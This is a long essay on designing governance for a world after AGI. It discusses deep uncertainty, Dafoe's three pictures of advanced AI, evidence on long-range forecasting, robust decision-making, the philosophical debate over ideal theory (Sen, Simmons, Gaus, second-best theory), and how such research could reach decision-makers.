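A designer would have to guess how much people could still resist, how fast the rules would need to change, and many other facts about a future world. People can often cope with not knowing the future. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but if past records show that about one in a thousand burns each year, it can set a premium that covers the losses. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this kind of ignorance "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody has good grounds for stating the probabilities.

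Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, later described a harder case. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. which model describes how the parts of the system affect one another
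2. how probable the possible values of the main variables are
3. how to value the outcomes.

A fire insurer knows what causes fires, has records of how often they happen, and can measure the losses in money. Someone designing a post-AGI constitution lacks comparable knowledge. Economists disagree about what happens to wages when machines can do every job, there is no record for estimating how often an AI developer would seize power, and Bostrom and colleagues list twelve desiderata without assigning them weights.

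Disagreement about the model is the hardest of the three to resolve. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model called World3 to argue that economic growth would outstrip the Earth's capacity within a century. Economists objected that World3 left out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or replace it. Other critics pointed out that the same model, used in the late nineteenth century, would have predicted a similar catastrophe, because nobody then could have foreseen the Green Revolution in farming. Lempert and colleagues concluded that no test can settle which structure is right for a model of the distant future, since forecasters can check a weather model every day but checking World3 would have taken a century.

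The standard way to decide under risk is to give each possible world *w* a probability *p*(*w*), score each design *d* in each world, and choose the design with the highest average:

*V*(*d*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *p*(*w*) × score(*d*, *w*)

This works well for one person who trusts the probabilities. It tends to fail in a dispute, because the parties can see which probabilities favour which policy. Lempert and colleagues observed that in debates on climate change, the available evidence supports a wide range of futures, so each side can be expected to choose the probabilities that suit the position it already holds.

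### Seven unknowns

A design for post-AGI institutions would depend on the seven facts listed below. It would also depend on many others, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in war.

| Unknown | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does one developer dominate AI? | The main task is to restrain that developer | The main task is to coordinate many developers |
| Does the change take months rather than decades? | Institutions have to be ready beforehand | Governments can adjust existing ones as they learn |
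| Do a few owners receive most of the output? | Most people depend on taxes or shared ownership | Wages and savings still support most people |
| Do people keep bargaining power? | Strikes and refusals can still check a ruler | Something else has to enforce the limits |
| Do AI systems count as members of society? | The rules must cover their votes, copies and welfare | The law can treat them as property |
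| Do AI systems reliably do what their developers intend? | They can help to enforce the rules | The rules must limit what anyone lets them do |
| Can states check one another's AI work? | They can agree on limits and verify them | They have to rely on trust or on a common authority |

If any combination of answers is possible, there are 2⁷ = 128 different worlds. Suppose a researcher is well informed and has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each question, independently of the others. The chance of being right on all seven is

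0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082

or about 8 per cent. That is ten times better than tossing a coin for each answer, which would succeed once in 128 attempts, and the researcher would on average get about five of the seven right. But a constitution drawn up for the researcher's favourite world would still be for the wrong world eleven times out of twelve. Even someone who is right 90 per cent of the time on each question would have the whole picture less than half the time.

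Assuming that the answers are independent makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. If one developer dominates, a few owners probably receive most of the output and other people probably lose bargaining power, so a researcher who is right about the first is more likely to be right about the other two. If the seven questions reduced to three independent ones, the chance of getting everything right would rise to 0.7³, or 34 per cent. Not every proposal depends on all seven answers, either. A rule against selling votes could make sense in nearly all 128 worlds, and a plan that depends on only two of the answers has a 49 per cent chance of fitting the world that results.

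But most of these questions have more than two possible answers. For example, two or three developers might dominate, and people might keep bargaining power in some countries but lose it in others. With three possible answers to each of the seven questions, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible worlds. Most constitutions also depend on many of the answers at once, because they have to establish who belongs, who decides, who pays and who enforces the rules.

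### Dafoe's three pictures

Researchers usually start from a picture of advanced AI that settles many of the answers together, rather than working through such lists one answer at a time. In September 2020, two years after his agenda, Dafoe published a shorter essay on the field that describes three of these pictures.

In the superintelligence picture, someone builds a superintelligent agent, perhaps after a rapid series of self-improvements. Books by Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky describe this picture. Developers who believe they are in a race that only one can win have a strong incentive to neglect safety, so the first task of governance is to manage the race. The next is what Dafoe called constitution design, in which the developer has to place control of the system in some institution and decide how to share what the system produces.

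The second picture is an ecology of many AI systems, some resembling agents and others more like services or corporations, that together outperform people at the tasks that matter most. Dafoe gave two examples. In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, machine agents displace people economically and compete with one another until most of these agents live at subsistence level. There is no single moment when superintelligence takes over. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, instead expected many AI services, each superhuman at a narrow task, and thought they would be easier to make safe than one general agent.

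In the third picture, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. It doesn't have to resemble an agent or be especially powerful to change society. It could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper, let a few firms dominate markets, or weaken nuclear deterrence by making submarines and missile launchers easier to find. According to Dafoe, most economists and policy analysts hold something close to this view.

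People look for different kinds of harm depending on which of the three pictures they have in mind. Someone who imagines a single superintelligent agent looks for the person who could prevent a disaster just before it happens, such as the engineer who decides whether to switch the system on. Dafoe thought the other two pictures make it easier to see structural risks, which are hard to blame on anyone in particular. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but no inventor or driver could have prevented these by taking more care. In the general-purpose picture, existing governments, courts and markets also have much more influence on the outcome.

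A constitution-maker would have a different job in each of the three pictures. In the first, the constitution governs one system and the people who control it, and it may have to be right at the first attempt. In the second, it must provide rules for a changing population of machines, including rules about which of them count as members. In the third, most of the work is reform of tax, competition law and arms control, and "constitution" may be too grand a word. A clause limiting how the leading developer may use its system would be vital in the first picture and nearly irrelevant in the third.

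Dafoe did not choose among the pictures, which he said can overlap. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence, for example, still has to know what kind of economy and international order it would emerge in. Because he was so unsure which forces would matter most, he wanted a broad portfolio of research with close links to computer science, social science and policy. He admitted that this makes it harder to set priorities than it is for a researcher who thinks most subjects don't matter and can ignore them. Research on ideal governance faces a similar trade-off. Designers have to keep to general principles if they allow for all three pictures. They can work out the details if they commit to one, but risk those details being useless.

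### From Wells to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Dafoe's 2020 essay also considers a future in which competition in AI research, especially military research, endangers the whole world, and governments want to bring it under international control. Such a future could take very many forms, depending on how strong governments are, what the dangers are and how people perceive them, and at which points anyone can control the research. Dafoe predicted that any attempt to write a plan or blueprint many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail".

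His example was the control of nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and described their effects on world politics. His account helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see that avoiding a catastrophic arms race would require global control of such weapons. Wells was right about the aim more than thirty years before governments tried to achieve it.

The attempt in 1945 and 1946 depended on matters that no one could have deduced from that aim. Dafoe listed American and Soviet bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, the rules of the new UN Security Council, business interest in nuclear energy, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Individuals mattered a great deal. He thought the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious of the plans, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar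 Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly.

The example supports only a narrower claim than the prediction, that a planner in 1913 would have lacked most of the facts that decided the outcome. Governments never tried a detailed plan by Wells for international control, and the plan that did fail was only months old. If that plan failed because the bargain was lopsided, an earlier study of what each side would accept might have helped.

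The prediction is also about blueprints, which are more detailed than ideals. Wells's general aim remained useful for three decades because it depended on few assumptions, mainly that the weapons would be terribly destructive and that more than one country could build them. But it did not cover who should inspect a uranium mine, or what should happen if a country refused. Ideal governance as Dafoe described it in 2018 was meant to answer such questions, down to the voting rules, and these details are the parts of a plan that depend most on circumstances.

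### Forecasts made decades ahead

Designing governance for the world after AGI would take less guesswork if someone could forecast what that world will be like. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on whether people can make accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead. His employer, Open Philanthropy, makes grants based on such forecasts. He searched for studies of old forecasts and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

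The most common problem was vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. We can't tell whether this came true, because it could refer to a machine that can only pass IQ tests or to one that beats people at chess. Another forecast from the same year was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no mention of how accurate they had to be. Some forecasters were more careful. One predicted in 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which we can compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

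Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. When researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser tried to judge a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident or suitably cautious. Forecasts could seldom be compared with a simple benchmark, such as extending the previous trend, to see whether they had been difficult. Few forecasters had a clear incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. When one method did better than another, few studies could show why, and it was unclear whether the results applied to a grantmaker's own questions.

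Almost nobody had tested long-range forecasting properly, so this evidence does not show that it fails. But forecasts about the seven unknowns above would also be hard to judge. "People keep bargaining power" is no easier to judge than "high-IQ machines". A forecaster would first have to replace it with something measurable, such as the number of successful strikes, but that might not be a good measure of bargaining power in a world without jobs.

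A better test came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose study of political experts Kahneman and Klein had cited against long-term forecasting. In 1988 and 1997 he had also asked a few people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 the last of these had come due. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and another was about which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes.

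They scored each forecast with the Brier rule. If *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*f* − *x*)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. When specialists thought a country would more likely than not acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. The specialists therefore knew something useful and were not merely predicting proliferation more often. On borders they had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew with the forecast horizon two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

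This is the best evidence that experts can sometimes predict events 25 years ahead, but the study was small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues stressed that they had asked easy questions in a calm period of history. Forecasters knew which governments were trying to acquire nuclear weapons and could start from how often countries had acquired them before, whereas anyone forecasting life after AGI has no such record to start from.

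The closest parallel in the study is nuclear war, which had also never happened since more than one country had the weapons. In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two rows. The two groups gave nearly the same answers for the longer horizons, so the specialists' better record so far doesn't help narrow the range. Their lead also depended on peace, which might not have lasted. If war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else, because they were the most confident that it wouldn't.

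The forecasts also depended heavily on participants' theories of deterrence. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile predicted a higher risk of war. The correlation between belief in robust deterrence and the forecast risk was −0.55 at ten years and −0.77 at a hundred, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With 34 people these figures are rough, but they suggest that the further ahead people look, the more their forecasts depend on their model of how the world works. If so, a survey of experts on life after AGI would mostly show how many hold each of Dafoe's three pictures.

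### Choosing without a forecast

Lempert and colleagues proposed choosing actions now that would turn out tolerably well across many futures, instead of trying to predict the future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) summarizes this approach, called robust decision-making.

The calculation uses regret, an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of a design in some world is the difference between its score there and the score of the best available design:

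regret(*d*, *w*) = max<sub>*d*′</sub> score(*d*′, *w*) − score(*d*, *w*)

This example compares three forms of governance in three invented worlds. In the first world, AI makes weapons of mass destruction cheap, and someone has to stop their spread quickly. In the second, a faction tries to capture whatever central body exists. In the third, AI spreads slowly among many firms and countries. The forms of governance are a central authority with wide powers, a system in which several parties must all consent to important decisions, and a temporary charter that grants limited powers and lapses unless the members renew it. The scores, out of ten, are also invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

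| Design | Cheap weapons | Attempted capture | Slow spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | 9 (0) | 2 (6) | 3 (3) | 6 |
| Shared vetoes | 1 (8) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 8 |
| Temporary charter | 5 (4) | 5 (3) | 6 (0) | 4 |

The charter's largest regret is smaller than any other design's, so Savage's rule selects it, even though another design clearly beats it in each of the first two worlds. Its members would never be much worse off than if they had known which world was coming.

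The average-score method gives different people different answers. Suppose Anna gives the world of cheap weapons a probability of 50 per cent and divides the rest equally between the other two. For her the central authority averages 5.75, the charter 5.25 and shared vetoes 4. Ben gives it only 20 per cent, and for him shared vetoes average 5.8, the charter 5.4 and the central authority 3.8. Each would reject the other's first choice. But the charter scores only half a point below Anna's first choice and 0.4 below Ben's, so they could accept it while still disagreeing about how likely cheap weapons are.

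In practice analysts use far more than three worlds. Lempert and colleagues recommended hundreds to millions, which a computer generates by varying the assumptions of a model. People then propose a strategy, and the computer searches for worlds in which the strategy fails badly. They revise it and search again. They also repeat the test under different values, and look for low regret across a wide range of cases, not only in the worst one.

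The RAND team tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century and found that no fixed policy was robust. The best candidate set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost rose too high. It did well in a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the result. The team then asked colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against those. They described the work as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations. The temporary charter does well in the invented table for a similar reason, since it leaves later decisions to people who will know which world they are in. Its scores depend on the members being able to let it lapse, which would be doubtful if the charter had given someone control of the most capable AI.

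### What planners learn

The designers need a list of worlds before they can begin, and adding one world can change which design wins. They might add a fourth world, in which a crisis arrives just as the charter expires. If the central authority scores 7 there, shared vetoes 4 and the charter 0, the charter's largest regret rises to 7 and the central authority wins with a largest regret of 6. This happens however unlikely the fourth world is, because Savage's rule ignores probabilities. Lempert and colleagues thought their method was most vulnerable when the listed worlds are not varied enough, and they preferred including some impossible worlds to missing an important one. They also noted that Savage's rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and that people can manipulate it by lying about what they expect.

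Designers also need to agree on the scores, or at least on which sets of scores to try. Someone willing to accept considerable danger to keep power shared might give shared vetoes a 6 in the world of cheap weapons. Shared vetoes would then have a largest regret of 3 across the original three worlds and would beat the charter. To compare regrets across worlds, designers must also accept that a point lost in one world matters as much as a point lost in another.

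Analysts can repeat the calculation with other values and report which choice follows from each set. They can't do much to make the scores themselves more reliable. For the environment, the RAND team had a model that linked population, output and pollution, and a century of data to constrain it. Nobody has a comparable model of how a veto would work among owners of superhuman AI. Each score would be a designer's guess, and generating a million of them would add no information beyond the designer's assumptions. Robust decision-making can help with unknown probabilities and, to some extent, with disputed values, but it helps much less when nobody knows how the system works.

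Dafoe answered this kind of objection by arguing that people learn from making plans they will never use. He quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He said he had learned a great deal about international control through research and conversation, and that he could apply this knowledge to whatever situation arose, though he found it hard to write down. This fits his broader view that most of the value of such research lies in the people it trains.

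Anna and Ben could learn something of this kind from their table. If the other two worlds are equally likely, the central authority has the best average only when the chance of cheap weapons is above 43 per cent, shared vetoes only when it is below 27 per cent, and the charter in between. Anna and Ben might find that they disagree about how likely cheap weapons are, rather than about liberty as they had thought. Companies have reported similar benefits from thinking through several futures. Lempert and colleagues cite an example from the literature on scenarios, in which Shell responded more nimbly to the collapse of oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already considered such a collapse. However, this is a single success story without a comparison group, and companies have less reason to publicize exercises that did not help.

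The defence of planning is plausible, but it includes the concession that the plans themselves may be worth little. It helps explain why years of thought about ideal governance could produce so few written results, since what a planner learns may be real and useful without being an answer that others can check.

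## Whether choosing between institutions requires an ideal

Even if planners overcame all these difficulties and agreed on the best constitution for a world with AGI, it might be no help to a government choosing between two AI bills this year. Dafoe's first reason for drawing up ideals was that people steer events better when they know what they want to achieve. Political philosophers have disagreed about this for about twenty years, mostly in response to the work of John Rawls.

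### Rawls's ideal theory

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used "ideal theory" to mean the study of the principles that would govern a perfectly just society. He assumed that nearly everyone in it accepts and follows the principles, and that it is not too poor or troubled to apply them. He still allowed for ordinary human motives, and he ruled out principles that human psychology would make unstable. Non-ideal theory covers what to do about injustice, including when citizens may break an unjust law. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first, because it supplies a standard for judging existing institutions and a long-term goal for reforming them.

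Dafoe makes a similar assumption when he asks what people would build if they could cooperate, setting aside mistrust much as Rawls set aside disobedience. But Rawls mainly wanted principles, and left open whether private or public ownership of industry would satisfy them better, whereas Dafoe wanted details down to the voting rules. Doubts about whether anyone can identify ideal institutions therefore affect Dafoe's programme more than Rawls's.

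### Sen's mountains

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued, against Rawls, that people can compare two institutions without first identifying the best one. In his analogy, people can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring both, without knowing that Everest is taller than either.

He also thought that knowing the best one would not be enough to compare two others. In an example from openDemocracy's account of the book, believing that the Mona Lisa is the perfect painting doesn't settle whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh. The two differ from the Mona Lisa in different ways, and the viewer still has to decide which differences matter more.

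Some choices about AI can be made without an ideal. *How to Make the Future Better*, by the research organisation Forethought, lists steps that might improve the world after AGI. One is stronger security against the theft of AI models by autocracies. A government can decide that it doesn't want a dictator to have a stolen model without first designing a post-AGI constitution.

One possible reply, from a reviewer in the French journal La Vie des idées, is that everyone knows what height is, whereas people who argue about justice are partly arguing about what to measure. This is a fair point, but it shows that people need a measure, not that they need an ideal. The twelve desiderata of Bostrom and colleagues are a rough measure. They still lack weights, but a researcher would need the same weights to identify the ideal.

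Wiens developed this into a general objection in *Against Ideal Guidance* (2014). If philosophers choose an ideal by asking which possible society best realizes values such as liberty and equality, they can rank the available options directly by those values, and the ideal adds nothing. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller later criticized the argument, and in 2023 Wiens accepted that their criticisms were "largely correct". He now defends the narrower claim that ideals are uninformative for certain purposes and may be informative for others.

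The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns agreed with Sen that her colleagues spend too much time on ideals, but in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) she argued that he had generalized from easy cases. Anyone can recognize a blatant injustice, but comparing two kinds of welfare state is much harder. Choosing between a central AI authority and a system of shared vetoes is at least as hard. Thinking about an ideal might help people discover how much security they would trade for liberty, but thinking about a police state might help them just as much.

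### Simmons's climber

A. John Simmons replied to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He accepted that we can compare two peaks without knowing about a third. But a climber who wants to reach the highest peak must also know where each path leads. The easiest way up may end on a minor summit, with a deep valley between it and the highest one. Similarly, each reform in a series can make a society more just, while the series as a whole takes it further from the best state it could have reached.

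A country that supervises its several AI companies badly might score 5 out of 10 on an invented scale for its arrangements. It could merge the companies into one national project, which officials would find easy to inspect, and score 7. Or it could keep them separate and train independent inspectors, which would take longer and score 6 at first. A direct comparison favours the merger. But the heads of the national project might then become powerful enough to block any further reform, while the inspectors could later join an international system that scores 9. In that case, choosing the merger would leave the country two points worse off in the long run.

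Real proposals can have the same problem. Forethought suggests that democracies could speed up their own AI development to keep autocracies from dominating the world. It also warns against letting any single country dominate, because even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs human labour for its economy or army. Faster development in one democracy might be better than an autocratic lead and still make it more likely that a single country dominates.

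Simmons's reply shows that reformers have to look beyond the next step, but not that they have to know the ideal. In the invented example, the government needed to know that it could not undo the merger. It could have learned this by studying how state monopolies have resisted reform, without knowing anything about the arrangement that scores 9. When a government can't tell what a reform will lead to, it can also favour steps that are easy to reverse, such as a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

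That advice is not enough when a good institution works only because people can't easily reverse it. A court that the government can abolish next year will not restrain the government much. Before creating a court that nobody can abolish, people need some idea of the system it will belong to, and an ideal, or at least a partial one, can provide that.

### Half of a good design

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of second best. An efficient economy meets certain conditions, such as prices equal to the cost of producing one more unit. They showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. Suppose a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. The monopolist charges too much and so sells too little, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly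 without regulating the pollution may therefore make people worse off overall.

The same thing can happen with political institutions. Let *A* be an international authority that can shut down any AI project, and *B* be a court that can overrule shutdown orders. The scores are invented.

| | No court | Court |
|---|---|---|
| **No authority** | 6 | 4 |
| **Authority** | 3 | 10 |

With neither, each government deals with dangerous projects in its own territory. An authority without a court is an attractive prize for a tyrant. A court without an authority slows down the governments' own emergency orders and puts nothing in their place. If *A* and *B* equal 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

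score = 6 − 3*A* − 2*B* + 9*AB*

Each feature does harm by itself, and the gain of 9 appears only when both are present. A reformer who counts the ideal's features would think that one is better than none, and would move the world from 6 to 3 or 4. A reformer who accepts only steps that are improvements in themselves would reject each feature and stay at 6 permanently.

Knowing that the complete design scores 10 is therefore useful if the reformer also knows the other three scores and how likely the second feature is to follow the first. Let *p* be that probability. Creating the court first gives an expected score of 4 + 6*p*, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above one third. Creating the authority first gives 3 + 7*p*, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above about 43 per cent. The court should therefore come first, but if *p* is only 20 per cent, governments should create neither. They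 could also sign a treaty under which neither takes effect without the other.

Reformers often don't know how institutions interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers can achieve neither the ideal nor the true second best, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy under quite general assumptions. Lipsey disputed this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), stressing that the effect of any one change depends on its setting. Lipsey's caution seems the better guide for AI institutions, because the authority in the example could be the most valuable part of a system or the most dangerous, depending on how good the rest of the system is.

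An ideal that assumes cooperation also creates a second-best problem. If every country kept its promises, a treaty limiting AI development would need no inspectors. Dismissing the inspectors today would make the world look more like that ideal but would make cheating easier.

### Gaus's choice

The philosopher Gerald Gaus combined the mountains and the interactions in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He gave a small example in a later reply to his critics (Gaus 2018). In it, a society has to organize public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each of the four to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. With ten things to organize, there would be 59,049. The scores below are ones that a certain kind of market socialist might give.

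| Arrangement | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| One step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods is part of the ideal, but while the market still sets incomes, the rich may buy more influence over the vote than they had over the officials. Putting officials in charge of incomes moves the society away from democratic control but may make the distribution fairer. The socialist has to choose between taking the gain of 10 and getting closer to the ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls The Choice.

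He then asks how the socialist can know that the ideal scores 100. Economists and political scientists have studied societies in which markets set most incomes and allocate most jobs, so they can estimate the effects of changing one thing in them. They know very little about arrangements two or three changes away, including the ideal. Gaus expected people to revise their view of the ideal as they came closer and learned more, and perhaps to find that they had already passed it. Popper had a similar worry about changing ideals.

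A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that taking the 60 rules out the ideal for good, and that a society that moves to 40 instead either reaches the ideal, with probability *q*, or stays at 40. Moving towards the ideal has the better expected score only if

40 + 60*q* > 60

so *q* has to be above one third. If the ideal turns out to be worth 70 when people get there, *q* has to be above two thirds. Doubts about the route and doubts about the destination both count against giving up the sure gain.

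How often people face The Choice depends on how strongly institutions interact. Gaus borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which a design has *N* features and each feature's contribution to the design's score depends on *K* others. If *K* is zero, reformers can improve each feature separately and reach the best design. If every feature depends on all the others, changing one effectively gives the design a new random score. In that case, with ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 designs, each with ten neighbours that differ from it in one feature. The chance that a design scores higher than all ten is 1 in 11, so on average about 93 designs are local peaks, where a reformer who changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements gets stuck.

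Wiens (2017) warned that a metaphor such as the mountain range can blind people to parts of a subject if they let it define the subject. Gaus answered that "peak" and "height" have exact meanings in the model, as "player" does in game theory. They do, but we can't tell from exact definitions how large *K* is for real institutions. Gaus cited the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found in long fieldwork that changing one rule could lead to very different outcomes. However, Elkins and colleagues found that in a dataset of hundreds of constitutions, those that were easily amended lasted longer. That pattern would be surprising if every feature depended on all the others. The features of a constitution probably depend on some of the others but not all, which leaves some room for improving one feature at a time.

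Gaus's case for nearby reforms is also weaker for AI than for ordinary politics, because he assumes that people understand arrangements close to their own. A country could keep every word of its constitution while AI systems replaced its soldiers, clerks and most of its taxpayers. Its score might then fall from 50 to 20 without any reform, and an estimate of the gain from a small change might be wrong because it was made for the old conditions. People in that country would know less about arrangements close to their own than Gaus's socialist does. They would still know more about those arrangements than about a distant ideal, but the difference would be smaller than the one Gaus described.

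### Gillis's defence

In 2022 Rory Gillis defended research on ideal AI governance against the charges that ideals are dangerous, discourage people, and don't help anyone act. On the first charge, he argued that a utopia can leave people free to live as they like, and that its supporters can treat it as a goal they can revise instead of a fixed plan.

Gillis answered the third charge by arguing that ideals give people positive objectives. Some researchers could choose a broad direction and leave others to work out the steps, much as a strategist leaves technical standards to engineers. He also thought ideals could guide nearer decisions, and used an example from a 2021 World Economic Forum report on the future of work. If people want AI to do only the dull jobs, developers should aim for systems that work alongside humans. If people want AI to do all the work, governments should consider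 policies such as a universal basic income.

Sen could reply that a minister choosing between retraining grants and cash payments can compare what each would do for people who lose their jobs this year. Gillis has a better case where today's policy will be hard to replace. American employers began to offer health insurance on a large scale during the wage controls of the Second World War, and tens of millions of people still depend on a job for their cover. A government that expected most jobs to disappear would have a reason not to tie more benefits to employment, but that reason depends more on a forecast about jobs than on a view about whether a life without work is ideal.

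The theory of second best poses a problem for the other half of the example. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would run short of money just as people came to need it, so it also requires a tax on something else, such as the profits of automated firms. Gaus's argument limits what Gillis can gain by allowing updates. A country that closes its training colleges because it expects AI to do everything can reverse the decision in ten years, but it will then have a generation of workers without skills.

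Gillis considered the objection that nobody knows how AI will develop. He replied that a good strategy might be reachable by several routes, and that making plans can clarify what people want even if they never carry them out. His first reply works for general aims, such as sharing the gains widely, but not for the details of institutions. In an online discussion of one attempt to design institutions for AGI from first principles, a commenter found the objection that such designs miss details of the situation compelling. The right tools depend on what the technology is, how easily others can copy it, and who profits from releasing it. An agency can inspect a few dozen sites if dangerous AI requires a huge data centre, but it would have to search people's homes if the AI runs on a laptop. A citizen who favours inspection in the first case may well oppose it in the second. The commenter still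 saw some value in looking for practices that would hold up in the worst cases.

Gillis said the plans need not be very precise, so his defence justifies a broad sense of direction much better than it does the detailed constitutional proposals Dafoe asked for.

### What is left of the agenda

Research on values and principles, one of the three parts of Dafoe's cluster, remains useful even if Sen is right. His argument removes the reason to describe a perfect society first, but every comparison he recommends needs a measure, and the list of desiderata lacks the weights for one. Researchers can work on these weights by asking people to choose between concrete options, such as a faster shutdown procedure and a stronger right of appeal.

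These objections count more heavily against research on institutions and mechanisms. Lipsey and Lancaster's result counts against lists of good features for governments to adopt one by one, but it makes studying combinations of features, and the order in which to introduce them, more valuable. Gaus's argument counts against making large sacrifices now for a complete master plan. Neither is a reason to stop testing single mechanisms, and Simmons's point favours research into which decisions about AI will be hard to undo, which needs no master plan. Historians and political scientists already have evidence on this from monopolies, emergency powers and treaties.

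This criticism mostly doesn't apply to positive visions, because their main purpose was to encourage cooperation rather than to rank options. Even Wiens allows that ideals can inspire reformers. But it is difficult to get people to share a vision. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes a trade-off in Gaus's work: people who think alike notice few alternatives, while a diverse society notices more but disagrees about what it is looking for. The United States and China might both endorse a future in which everyone is rich and nobody is conquered, but they would still have to negotiate over who may inspect whose data centres.

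## Who would use the answers

Negotiators arguing over inspections would at least have a use for research on inspections. It is harder to say who would have used a constitution for a world with AGI. Researchers who want their work to do good often ask about its path to impact, the chain of steps by which a piece of research would change a decision and so an outcome. The chain has five links:

1. a finding
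2. a reader with the power to act on it
3. a decision that is still open
4. adoption of what the finding recommends
5. a better outcome than there would otherwise have been.

All five links have to hold for the research to improve the outcome, so if one is missing, the strength of the others doesn't matter. If each link holds half the time when the earlier ones do, the research improves the outcome one time in 32 (2⁵).

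### A case where every link held

Muehlhauser's late 2020 post *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* describes such a case. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear sites. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, senators from opposite parties. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' aides. By Nunn's account, building a consensus among senators took three or four weeks. The resulting act provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help the successor states dismantle their stockpiles, and by 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

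The report may deserve less credit than this suggests. In notes published with the post, Open Philanthropy quotes Carter's own recollection that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. But this makes the case more instructive, because people who already want to act have the most use for research on how to do it.

### The links missing in 2020

The finding on post-AGI design was limited, since the twelve desiderata had no weights and could not be used to rank rival plans. It also had no obvious reader. Muehlhauser's employer focused on "transformative AI", which he defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus, and he found this understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most actors' planning horizons,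 and might be impossible to forecast even in broad strokes. A US senator elected in 2020 would face voters again in 2026, and no ministry was responsible for preparing for a world without work.

Nobody in government was drafting a constitution for AGI, so there was also no open decision for the research to inform. In 2020, officials at the European Commission were preparing a law on AI, but they had to decide which products, such as software that screens job applicants, needed checks before sale.

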